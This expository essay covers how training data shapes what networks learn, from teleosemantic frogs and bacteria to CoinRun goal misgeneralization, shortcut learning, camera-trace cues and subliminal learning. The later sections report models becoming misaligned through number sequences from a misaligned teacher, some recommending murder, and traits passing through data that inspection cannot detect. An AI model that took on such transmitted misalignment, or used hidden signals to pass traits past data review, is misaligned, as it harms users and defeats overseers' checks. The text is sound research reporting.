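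Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that a definition can't explain anything. If "selected for" just means "caused reproductive success", they argue, then the theory reduces to the claim that a trait caused success because it caused success. But the theory is meant to explain why hearts are common today, and the fact that pumping blood helped earlier animals reproduce does explain that. Sober's argument is stronger here, and the two sides may disagree less than their tone suggests. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that polar bears are white partly because white bears were better at hiding in the snow. They call this natural history and deny only that a general theory could cover all such cases.

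The frog is a harder case than the heart. By looking at causes, we can tell which property of the flies mattered, because frogs lived on the food in them and got nothing from their blackness. But we can't tell which property the frog detects. One frog might respond to any small, dark, moving thing, and another might somehow respond only to real flies. In a pond where every such thing is a fly, they eat the same meals and, if they are otherwise alike, leave the same number of tadpoles, so selection favors neither. Which kind evolves will depend on the variants that happen to arise and on the resources each takes to build. You could distinguish the two by flicking a small, dark pellet past them, since only the first would respond.

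### What past success depended on

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, in related accounts, define a trait's function as what it did in the past that explains why it spread or persisted. On Millikan's account, an inner signal that guides behaviour stands for whatever condition had to hold for that behaviour to do its job. The frog may snap at any black dot, but the snap produced a meal only when the dot was a fly, so the frog's signal stands for flies.

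Some marine bacteria show the difference between a cue and the condition behind it more clearly. In the northern hemisphere, tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface. Southern species have their magnets the other way round, so they also go down. A northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere would follow the pull up to the surface. Its cue is the magnetic pull, but following it worked in the past because it led to water low in oxygen.

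This approach also gives "evolutionary mismatch" a precise meaning. A mismatch is a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effect it was selected for, or makes it worse at doing so. Such a change need not be harmful. Mice may have mechanisms for escaping from cats, and these have nothing to help them escape from where there are no cats, but the mice are better off. In one type of mismatch, an organism misreads its surroundings because a cue no longer goes with the condition it used to indicate. This happens to the relocated bacterium, and on Westermarck's theory it also happened to unrelated children who grew up together in a kibbutz.

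Millikan's account explains what past success depended on, but a history of successes would not show which cue the bacteria used. If some northern bacteria had sensed oxygen directly, they would have swum to the same places and done equally well. Similarly, a trained network's log shows what the reward depended on, but not which cue the network used, since different cues might have led to the same reward.

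### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration uses a simple video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents, programs that learn to act from rewards, could handle levels they had not seen. The agent starts at the far left of each level, and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and enemies in between. A level ends when the agent dies, collects the coin or runs out of time. The agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin.

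Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, then put the coin at random places the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one it trained on.

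An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so its success rate alone doesn't show whether it was aiming for the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later rerun of the experiment in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points by being better at avoiding monsters and lava. When the researchers examined its behaviour, they saw it run straight past the coin.

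Could anyone have predicted this by reading the log of the 100,000 levels? Langosco and colleagues give a formula for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour, which multiplies how plausible each goal was beforehand by how well it predicts what the agent did. For two possible goals, it becomes a ratio:

odds of "coin" against "right-hand end" = prior odds × P(behaviour | coin) / P(behaviour | right-hand end)

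If the coin is always at the right-hand end, the two goals predict the same behaviour in every level. The fraction is then 1, so the odds after 100,000 levels are the same as before the first, and a longer log of the same kind would not change them.

A few levels with the coin moved would distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that just goes right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coin-seeking agent runs past a reachable coin in 5% of levels and an agent that just goes right does so in 45%. Each time we see the agent run past a coin, the odds that it just goes right increase by a factor of 9. Three such levels would turn even odds into 729 to 1.

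### When the cues separate in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents, each with randomly placed coins in a larger share of its training levels. They counted how often each agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and separately how often it died or got stuck, so that a lack of skill would not count as a wrong goal. They also calculated how often an agent would pick up a coin it could not see. Agents that had never trained with randomly placed coins got the coin slightly more often than that, but they still usually ran past it. Agents trained with randomly placed coins in just 2% of levels were much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares made this more likely still.

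The effect was larger than the number of moved coins would suggest, since 98% of the levels still rewarded going right. The reward at stake was also small. The standard agent in the 2023 rerun missed about 41% of moved coins, so if 2% of levels had moved coins, a similar agent would lose only about 8 coins per 1,000 levels (0.02 × 0.41). The effect may have been large because an agent soon solves the ordinary levels, so most of its later learning comes from the moved coins, much as it came from 50 of the 2,050 problems in the earlier example. Langosco and colleagues did not measure how much each level contributed.

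Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated this result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level during training. The agent still learned to find coins anywhere.

A little variation doesn't always work this well, so checking the log for whether the cues ever separated isn't enough to tell which one a network learned. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. Performance in fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.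 The logs of those runs would show that the reward came from the cheese and not from the corner, but the agents still headed for the corner.

The same thing happened in a game with keys and chests. The agent needed a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earned a reward, so the reward record would have listed only chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the difficult part. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

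Besides the rewards, a reader of the log can look up what the agent did in any training levels where the cues separated. This tests the agent's behaviour, but only at that point in training, and later updates may change it. The agent may also have learned to handle those levels without learning a rule that covers others.

These were small networks in simple games, so their failure rates are no guide to how often a modern language model would go wrong. But the argument about the log holds for networks of any size, because any two rules that produce the same action in every recorded situation fit the record equally well.

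### Does the agent have a definite goal?

There is still a fact about what the CoinRun agent learned. Its parameters have definite values after training, and they determine what it does, or how likely it is to do it, when someone moves the coin. An engineer could find out what it learned by repeating the training from the log and testing the new network, but not just by reading the log.

Fodor's grandmother knows what she selected her zinnias for, and on Fodor's view natural selection lacks this kind of intention. CoinRun's designers had one. They wanted the agent to collect the coin, and the reward matched that intention exactly, but the agents still learned to go right. A designer's intention can therefore settle what the training was for but leave open what the agents learned from it.

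In some cases the designers' intention is also missing from the log. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, a count that leaves out trials where the red line blocked the way. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training levels don't show which.

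It is less clear that an agent has a single goal at all. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward lay ahead. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed it should have stopped there. Instead, the actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The same training run had produced two parts that relied on different cues, neither of which was the coin.

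The wall experiment also ruled out "go to the wall" as a description of what the actor had learned, and supported "go right" instead. Langosco and colleagues accept that other descriptions might also fit. A test can distinguish only between descriptions that predict different behaviour in it, so further tests can shorten the list of possible goals but may not reduce it to one.

They also propose a way to judge from an agent's behaviour whether it has any goal. The method compares how well the agent's path is predicted by assuming it was heading for some goal and by assuming it was following a fixed set of reactions with no goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a program walking reliably to the wrong square had a goal, and only 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it came across a familiar route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger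 environments, and its result depends on which goals and reactions the researchers include.

There is a similar question about how to describe a frog that snaps at a pellet. On Millikan's account, the frog has made a mistake, because its signal stands for flies. Someone who describes the frog by what its eye detects would say that it correctly found a small, dark, moving thing. Experiments with pellets can't settle which description is better, because both predict that the frog will snap.

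## Do statistics of the training data predict which cue a network will use?

In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so counting how often each cue was right could not show whether the agents would follow the coin or head for the end. In most training data, two cues usually agree but sometimes disagree, and anyone with the log can count how often each one pointed to the right answer. If networks learned to use whichever cue was right most often, anyone could use those counts to tell what a network had learned before testing it.

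### Errors predicted from the frequency of texts

The best case for predicting behaviour from training data comes from language models. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed studying a language model as biologists often study an animal, starting with the problem that shaped it. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds each year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. A language model's main problem is to predict the next word of internet text, so the researchers predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity, and worse when the right answer was unlikely text.

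Their main example was the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". A shift of 13, called rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers. It is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2 and over 100 times as common as a shift of 12. The decoding method is the same for every shift, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded rot-13 far better than a shift of 2. It correctly decoded one rot-13 message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the researchers encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

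The likelihood of the answer mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The researchers made the unlikely strings by replacing some words in the news sentences with improbable ones of the same length and then shuffling the order.

They explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | answer) × P(answer)

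The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the letters of the cipher, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits the letters, so the second factor matters only if the model is slightly unsure about them. Suppose the letters favour the right answer over a wrong one by 20 to 1. If both answers are equally ordinary English, the odds stay at 20 to 1. If the wrong one is 100 times as likely to appear in English text, the odds become 5 to 1 in its favour. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4 carries out this calculation, only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it did. The letters and the ordinariness of the sentence are two cues to the answer, and the researchers worked out from the training data alone when the second cue would lead a model to a wrong answer.

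The same predictions held in several other tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. It was also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

The effects became smaller once developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o1, an early model of this kind. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, but a gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words on a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order much more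 reliably than into reverse alphabetical order. On acronyms, its accuracy was nearly the same whether it had to use the first letters of words (100%) or the second letters (99.9%), but the second kind took far more tokens.

Later reasoning models handle rare ciphers well. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested all 25 possible shifts on single words. Only three of the shifts (1, 3 and 13) are common. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort, decoded 98.4% of the words, against 79.5% for GPT-4o and 44% for Llama 3.1 405B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The test had 625 words, so o3-mini made ten mistakes. Even if all ten were on rare shifts, it decoded about 98% of the words with those shifts. The answers were all likely words, so the test doesn't show how o3-mini would do on unlikely ones. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel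 Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that the reasoning model o4-mini also did much better than GPT-4o on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training text than the shift cipher.

Longer messages still cause mistakes, but of a different kind. In *SubTokenTest*, by Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), GPT-5 got 40% of its answers exactly right on a mixture of shift-cipher and Morse-code tasks, but its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones. The mistakes look more like a few wrong characters than one sentence replaced by another.

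The newest models rarely fail at such simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. The mathematical and symbolic questions, which include reversing and sorting, came in groups of four variants, and it answered all four correctly on four tries each in 98.3% of those groups. Traces of the old pattern remain in 8% of the wrong answers, where the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors make up less than 1% of all attempts by the 18 models. Both percentages are approximate because another language model sorted the errors. The exam also doesn't vary how common a task is, so it can't measure the effect of frequency directly.

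The improvement is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' approach, because they hold that a full analysis must include every kind of training a model has had. But their predictions are only comparative. A 60-fold difference in frequency suggests that one cipher will be harder than another, but not by how much, and the size of that gap has changed greatly in three years.

### A less reliable cue can win

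The most obvious statistic to count for a cue is its predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested whether predictivity decides which cue a network uses. They also varied availability, which is how easily a given learner can extract and use a cue. The two are hard to separate in photographs, so they made artificial data that let them set each one independently.

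Each example belonged to one of two classes and had two hidden numbers, one for the "core" cue and one for the "shortcut" cue. A positive number pointed to one class and a negative number to the other. The core cue was right 90% of the time, and the researchers set the shortcut to be right 90% of the time or less. They then turned the two numbers into an input of 100 numbers by giving each cue its own random direction and multiplying it by a scale. Increasing a cue's scale made it stronger in the input but no more informative.

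A good classifier may reasonably make some use of a cue that is right 85% of the time, so the researchers compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They tested both on a grid of 900 points covering all combinations of the two cues, and measured how closely each one's answers followed the shortcut and how closely they followed the core cue. A classifier's reliance on the shortcut is the difference between these two measurements, scaled to run from −1 to +1. The network's shortcut bias is its reliance minus that of the best classifier.

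When the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core cue has one of 0.9, the best classifier makes little use of the shortcut. The two cues' errors were correlated in the researchers' setting, so the best classifier gives the core cue about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. It is right about 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core cue alone.

When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the stronger one. They also relied more on the shortcut than on the core cue when the shortcut was 64 times as strong but right only 85% of the time, so ranking the cues by how often they were right would have given the wrong prediction in that case.

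Deeper networks also had a larger shortcut bias than shallower ones trained on the same data. Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, were relatively unbiased, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced a bias. Statistics of the data alone could not have predicted these differences.

Hermann and colleagues found similar effects in pictures. In one set, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and an image network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was somewhat less predictive. This may explain why networks often use the background of a photograph, which is usually larger than the object in front. The researchers also trained networks on Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures, where the bird indicated the right answer 99% of the time. As they made the background more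 predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much more than it would have for the best classifier. Accuracy on those pictures improved when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

### One training step with two cues

A small calculation shows how a model comes to rely on a strong cue first. It uses a logistic model, which multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. There are two cues, and both weights start at zero. The label is +1 or −1, and each cue is +1 or −1 multiplied by its scale. Cue A is right 90% of the time and has a scale of 1, while cue B is right 85% of the time and has a scale of 8.

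At zero weights the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the error on every example is 0.5. Apart from its sign, the gradient for a cue is this error times the average of label × cue. That average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for A and 8 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 5.6 for B.

| | Cue A | Cue B |
|---|---|---|
| How often it is right | 90% | 85% |
| Scale | 1 | 8 |
| Average of label × cue | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.4 | 2.8 |
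| Weight after one step (learning rate 0.01) | 0.004 | 0.028 |
| Resulting change in the output (weight × scale) | 0.004 | 0.224 |

After one step, cue B moves the output 56 times as far as cue A. B's larger scale increases the gradient, and it also means the new weight multiplies a larger input. If A points to +1 and B to −1, the output is 0.004 − 0.224 = −0.22, so the model follows B, the less reliable cue.

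This early lead may not last. If the errors of the two cues are independent, the loss is lowest when each cue contributes the logarithm of its odds of being right. These contributions are ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 for A and ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for B, which require weights of about 2.20 and 0.22. The loss of a logistic model has a single minimum, so gradient descent with small enough steps will eventually reach these weights. The trained model will then follow A whenever the two cues disagree. But if the developer stops training too early, the model may still follow B.

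Hermann and colleagues' comparison suggests that nonlinear networks often don't make this correction. One likely reason is that they have another way to reduce the loss. Once a network uses cue B, most of its remaining errors are on the 15% of examples where B is wrong. A linear model can reduce those errors only by changing the weights it applies to every example, which leads it to A. A large nonlinear network can also learn the exceptions more or less one by one, so it can reach almost zero loss on the training data while still failing on new examples where B is wrong.

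### Why some patterns are learned first

Mathematicians have extended this kind of calculation from one step to a whole training run. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) collects, for all pairs of inputs, the similarities that appeared in the formula for a single step. Because these hardly change in very wide networks, mathematicians can solve the equations. The kernel splits into separate patterns over the inputs, called eigenfunctions, and each has a number, its eigenvalue λ, that sets how fast the network learns it. If the loss is the squared error, the error remaining in a pattern after time t is

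error(t) = error(0) × e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another an eigenvalue of 1. By the time the error in the first has fallen to 5% of its starting value, 74% of the error in the second remains.

Hermann and colleagues used this theory to compare linear networks with networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and leave positive inputs unchanged. They calculated how sensitive a trained network's output would be to a small change in the scale of either cue. For linear networks, they proved that the two sensitivities are always equal. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the first difference between them has the same sign as

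a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

Here a is the scale of a cue, and μ rises with its predictivity. A large enough scale can make up for lower predictivity, and when two cues are equally predictive, the network is always biased towards the one with the larger scale. For cues that are right 85% and 90% of the time, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so the formula predicts a bias towards the less reliable cue once its scale is about 1.24 times that of the other.

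The formula predicts the direction of the bias much better than its size. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the researchers' measure, so it could be too small to notice near the tipping point. The proof also assumes a very wide network, examples clustered tightly around their class average, and a simplified version of the ReLU kernel.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption that examples are tightly packed, because real data are more scattered. They study linear networks trained on data in which most examples fall into clusters that share a shortcut, such as waterbirds photographed over water, and a few fall into clusters where the shortcut fails. The large clusters produce the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns those patterns first.

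The large clusters also keep more influence after training has finished. In the simplest case, where the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, the weight on a cluster's pattern has the size

w = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster holds 95% of the data and another 5%, and m is 1 for both. If the examples lie close together, with v = 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. If they are scattered, with v = 0.5, the weights are 0.66 and 0.09. More scatter turns a small difference into a sevenfold one, although the sizes of the clusters are the same.

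This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are unbiased, because the two papers measure different things. Hermann and colleagues counted as bias only reliance on a cue beyond that of the best classifier. Lim and colleagues describe the solution that minimises the squared error, and when the data are noisy, that solution itself relies on common patterns. It works well as long as new data resemble the training data, but it fails on a waterbird in a wood. In the linear case, then, someone could predict the shortcut by measuring the size, position and spread of the clusters in the data.

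Predicting which cue other networks will use takes more than the data. Lim and colleagues measure a cue's availability by how closely it matches the top patterns of a network's kernel. In real images, they found that shortcuts had lower predictivity but higher availability than the cues people intended the networks to use. The kernel consists of the network's gradients, so calculating availability this way requires the network as well as the images. They also tested the common explanation that shortcuts arise because training keeps pushing the network to separate the classes by as wide a margin as possible. They show that a shortcut can still dominate with a penalty that restrains the margin, so the push for a wide margin can't be the only cause.

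The settings of the training run can also change the outcome. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, apply a theory that biologists use to study how strategies spread through a population. In their model, the players are the training examples. Each example's strategy is to train either the part of the network that detects the shortcut or the part that detects the core cue. Its payoff rises with the drop in its own loss, which depends on how closely the direction in which it pushes the parameters matches the update from the whole batch. Occasional random switches of strategy serve as mutations.

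Li and colleagues then show that when such switches are very rare, the population spends nearly all its time on the shortcut if every update uses the full data set, and on the core cue if updates use small random batches. The proof makes the strong assumptions that the network already contains a separate part for each cue and that each example has exactly one cue of each kind.

Their experiments are easier to interpret. They trained networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high ones, with colour as the shortcut. The networks learned colour quickly, and digit shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, even though the noise contained no information about the digits, while smaller batches reduced it. Changing the batch size doesn't change how often colour or shape predicts the correct label, so runs with the same predictivities ended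 up relying on colour to different degrees.

### Traces of the camera

Someone examining these data sets could have identified colour, background or the size of a shape as possible cues. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied cues that people can barely see. A photograph's pixels contain faint traces of the camera's make, aperture and exposure time, and of later processing such as resizing or JPEG compression, so a network given only the pixels still receives these traces.

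Camera settings can serve as cues because people photograph different things in different ways. In Re-LAION-2B, a very large collection of captioned images from the web, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Photos of weddings and eyewear tend to differ in aperture, and photos of birds and kitchens in exposure time. A network that has to tell birds from kitchens can therefore use exposure time as a partial cue.

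The researchers studied image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. To test whether an encoder's output contains the trace, they trained a linear classifier to name the compression or camera setting from the output alone. To test whether the trace interferes with recognising what a picture shows, they classified each picture by finding the most similar examples. In one version, examples of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture and all other examples had a different one. In the other version, they reversed this. An encoder that ignores compression is equally accurate in both, so the difference in accuracy shows how much the trace interferes.

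They first measured the link between compression and content in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their measure, Cramér's V, is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when they are perfectly associated. It was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. In four families of network, the encoders trained on ImageNet-21k contained more information about compression and camera settings, and these traces misled them more. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the two collections also differ in size and classes, and the training methods differed slightly.

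The researchers therefore created links of known strength between compression settings and classes. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one of them to each class in ImageNet-1k. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. At a probability of zero, compression gave no information about the class, and at 100% it gave as much as possible. Cramér's V roughly equalled the probability, so a probability of 80% gave a V of about 0.8.

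With no link, the encoder's output contained almost no information about compression, less than after training on the original photographs. As the link grew stronger, the output contained more of it, and compression misled the encoder more. The encoder also got better at detecting traces the researchers had not planted, such as those of resizing, aperture and camera make. It seems to have learned to pick up faint pixel-level detail in general.

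Strong links reduced accuracy on the ordinary test photographs. But when the researchers compressed the test photographs by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose with the strength of the link. Developers often test a network on images held back from the same source as the training data. Here, that test would have given higher scores as the network relied more on compression.

Camera settings gave a similar result. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B still had tags recording their camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the images' captions into 6,238 topics and built three training sets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample, with a V of 0.255 between topic and camera settings. The second kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396. The third evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered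 V to 0.166. These values aren't comparable with those for ImageNet, which concern compression. Encoders trained on the set with the strongest link were consistently the most easily misled and the worst at recognising content. Those trained on the set with the weakest link were the best at recognising content and tended to be the least easily misled.

In these runs, the amount of camera information in the encoder's output followed no such clear order. An encoder can contain a trace without depending on it, so finding a cue somewhere inside a network is poor evidence that the network uses it to choose its answers. In all the ImageNet encoders that the researchers examined, for example, a classifier could already identify compression accurately from the output of the second of five blocks of layers. This information faded in the later blocks of the encoder trained on the original photographs,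 but it kept getting clearer in the one trained with a strong planted link.

Removing the traces seems to help. When the researchers randomly changed the colours of training images, blurred them and turned some grey, compression and camera settings misled the encoder much less. Its accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on a test set of sketches, and from 34.5% to 37.7% on a set of artworks and other unusual renderings. Some of this gain may have other causes, since altering the colours also makes colour a less reliable cue during training.

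As with moonlight and the kangaroo rats, anyone with the full record could have calculated the links between compression, cameras and content, but they would first have had to suspect those links and decide how to divide the settings into categories and the captions into topics. Without such a suspicion, someone searching a data set with 100 recorded properties would have 100 tables to check against the labels for single properties, 4,950 for pairs and 161,700 for sets of three. Even someone who had produced the right table for ImageNet might have dismissed a value of 0.047 as negligible.

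In one experiment, Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on pictures from an image generator, Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality compression. A table of compression settings by class would have shown no differences, yet the encoders still detected compression and were misled by it about as much as those trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator had learned to imitate the compression traces in its own training images, along with their links to content. Another possibility is that an encoder that never sees compression vary has no reason to learn to ignore it. The table could not distinguish between these explanations, because the settings would be the same in either case.

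## Can data teach something that readers of the data cannot find in it?

Camera traces are hard to see in a photograph, but anyone who suspects them can measure them in the pixels. In some training data, people have found nothing even when they knew what to look for. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a language model can acquire a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers. They call it subliminal learning when a model picks up a trait from data whose content is unrelated to it.

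### From numbers to owls

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, 2026) is the researchers' full account. They made a "teacher" by giving GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's question). In it, they told the model that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 answers. A filter removed every answer that broke the required format, so the remaining answers contained only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. The researchers drew 10,000 of these at random.

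The "student" was another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the system prompt. The researchers trained it further on the 10,000 answers, going through them ten times, and then asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training. Preferences for the four other animals and five trees they tried also rose. Students showed no such rise when their teacher had no preference or preferred something else, so training on numbers in general can't explain the effect.

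More serious traits, such as misalignment, can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, a method known to make models give hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They banned 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. In another version, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless. About 8% of that student's answers were misaligned, including some that recommended murder.

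They also searched the number data for hidden references to the animals. They read the most frequent outputs and asked a language model to name the trait behind the data, but the model did no better than chance. They then put the examples into the student's prompt instead of training it on them. The student did not reliably favour the target animal with any number of examples, up to the entire dataset.

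### The same file, a different learner

The trait passed reliably only when the teacher and student started from the same model. A student built on a different model could train on the same file and show no reliable change. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other. According to an OpenAI developer, these two models share their starting parameters.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and a simplified version needs only the inner product from the earlier formula for a training step. Treat the model's liking for owls as one score and its answer to a number prompt as another. Let k be the inner product of their two lists of slopes, which measures how much a change that raises one score also raises the other. If a small training step of size c makes the teacher like owls more, its number score shifts by about c × k. The student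 then takes a step to reduce the squared difference between its own number score and the teacher's. With a learning rate of η, the student's owl score changes by

2η × (c × k) × k = 2ηck²

A square is never negative, so copying the teacher's numbers cannot lower the student's owl score. If k is −2, c is 0.1 and η is 0.05, the teacher's number score falls by 0.2, and training the student to copy that fall raises its owl score by 0.04.

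A different model has its own inner product, k′, between the same two scores. Even if its number score started equal to the teacher's, its owl score would change by 2ηckk′, which can be positive or negative. With a k′ of 3, the owl score would fall by 0.06. Over thousands of prompts, the k² terms add up, while the kk′ terms tend to cancel if k and k′ are unrelated.

The theorem covers a single small step in which the student sees the teacher's full output. The experiments used many steps on sampled and filtered answers, so the theorem suggests why the effect occurs but doesn't guarantee it. Cloud and colleagues also found the same pattern in a small handwritten-digit classifier. They gave it 50 extra outputs with no meaning, trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student to copy only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could then recognise digits, provided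 it had started with the teacher's parameters or had first learned to imitate the teacher's untrained outputs.

As in Tooby and Cosmides's condition about the existing design, a lesson of this kind depends on both the data and the learner. The same file of numbers could account for nearly all of the rise in one student's liking for owls and almost none of the rise in another's.

A learner's design also changes as it trains. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. In one set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Teachers built on copies from step 2,000 passed a preference for bears to students built on much later copies. With the roles swapped, the teachers preferred bears more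 strongly, but the students acquired almost none of the preference.

The training log includes the network's starting parameters, so in principle it contains everything needed to work out what the network learned. Someone who reads only the documents lacks those parameters.

### Replications

Nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly, because OpenAI has withdrawn fine-tuning for the models involved. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the part that used open models and confirmed the main finding. It also tested new traits, including admiration for Donald Trump. A student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and trained on numbers from a teacher with that trait named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student.

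The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Some Qwen students, including those with elephant, dog and tiger teachers, became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal. Preferences passed more weakly when the teachers continued chess openings instead of number sequences. Only about half of the replies from Qwen's animal students were valid one-word answers, down from 99%.

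The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from control sequences. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sequence from the panda teacher above a random control, was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. This is only weak evidence that the data contain nothing to find. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.53 puts their averages about 0.11 standard deviations apart. That gap is too small to classify a single sequence reliably, but with 10,000 sequences in each file, the random error in the difference between the averages is only about 0.014 standard deviations. Unless the 0.53 is a fluke, someone with both files could tell that they differed, but would have no reason to connect the difference with pandas.

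Small differences seem to add up during training. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored each training example by how much more probable it became when the model had the trait prompt. The score poorly predicted the effect of a single training step on that example, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. They then sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a student model on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and its student's shift towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. Some of that improvement comes from averaging out differences between individual examples.

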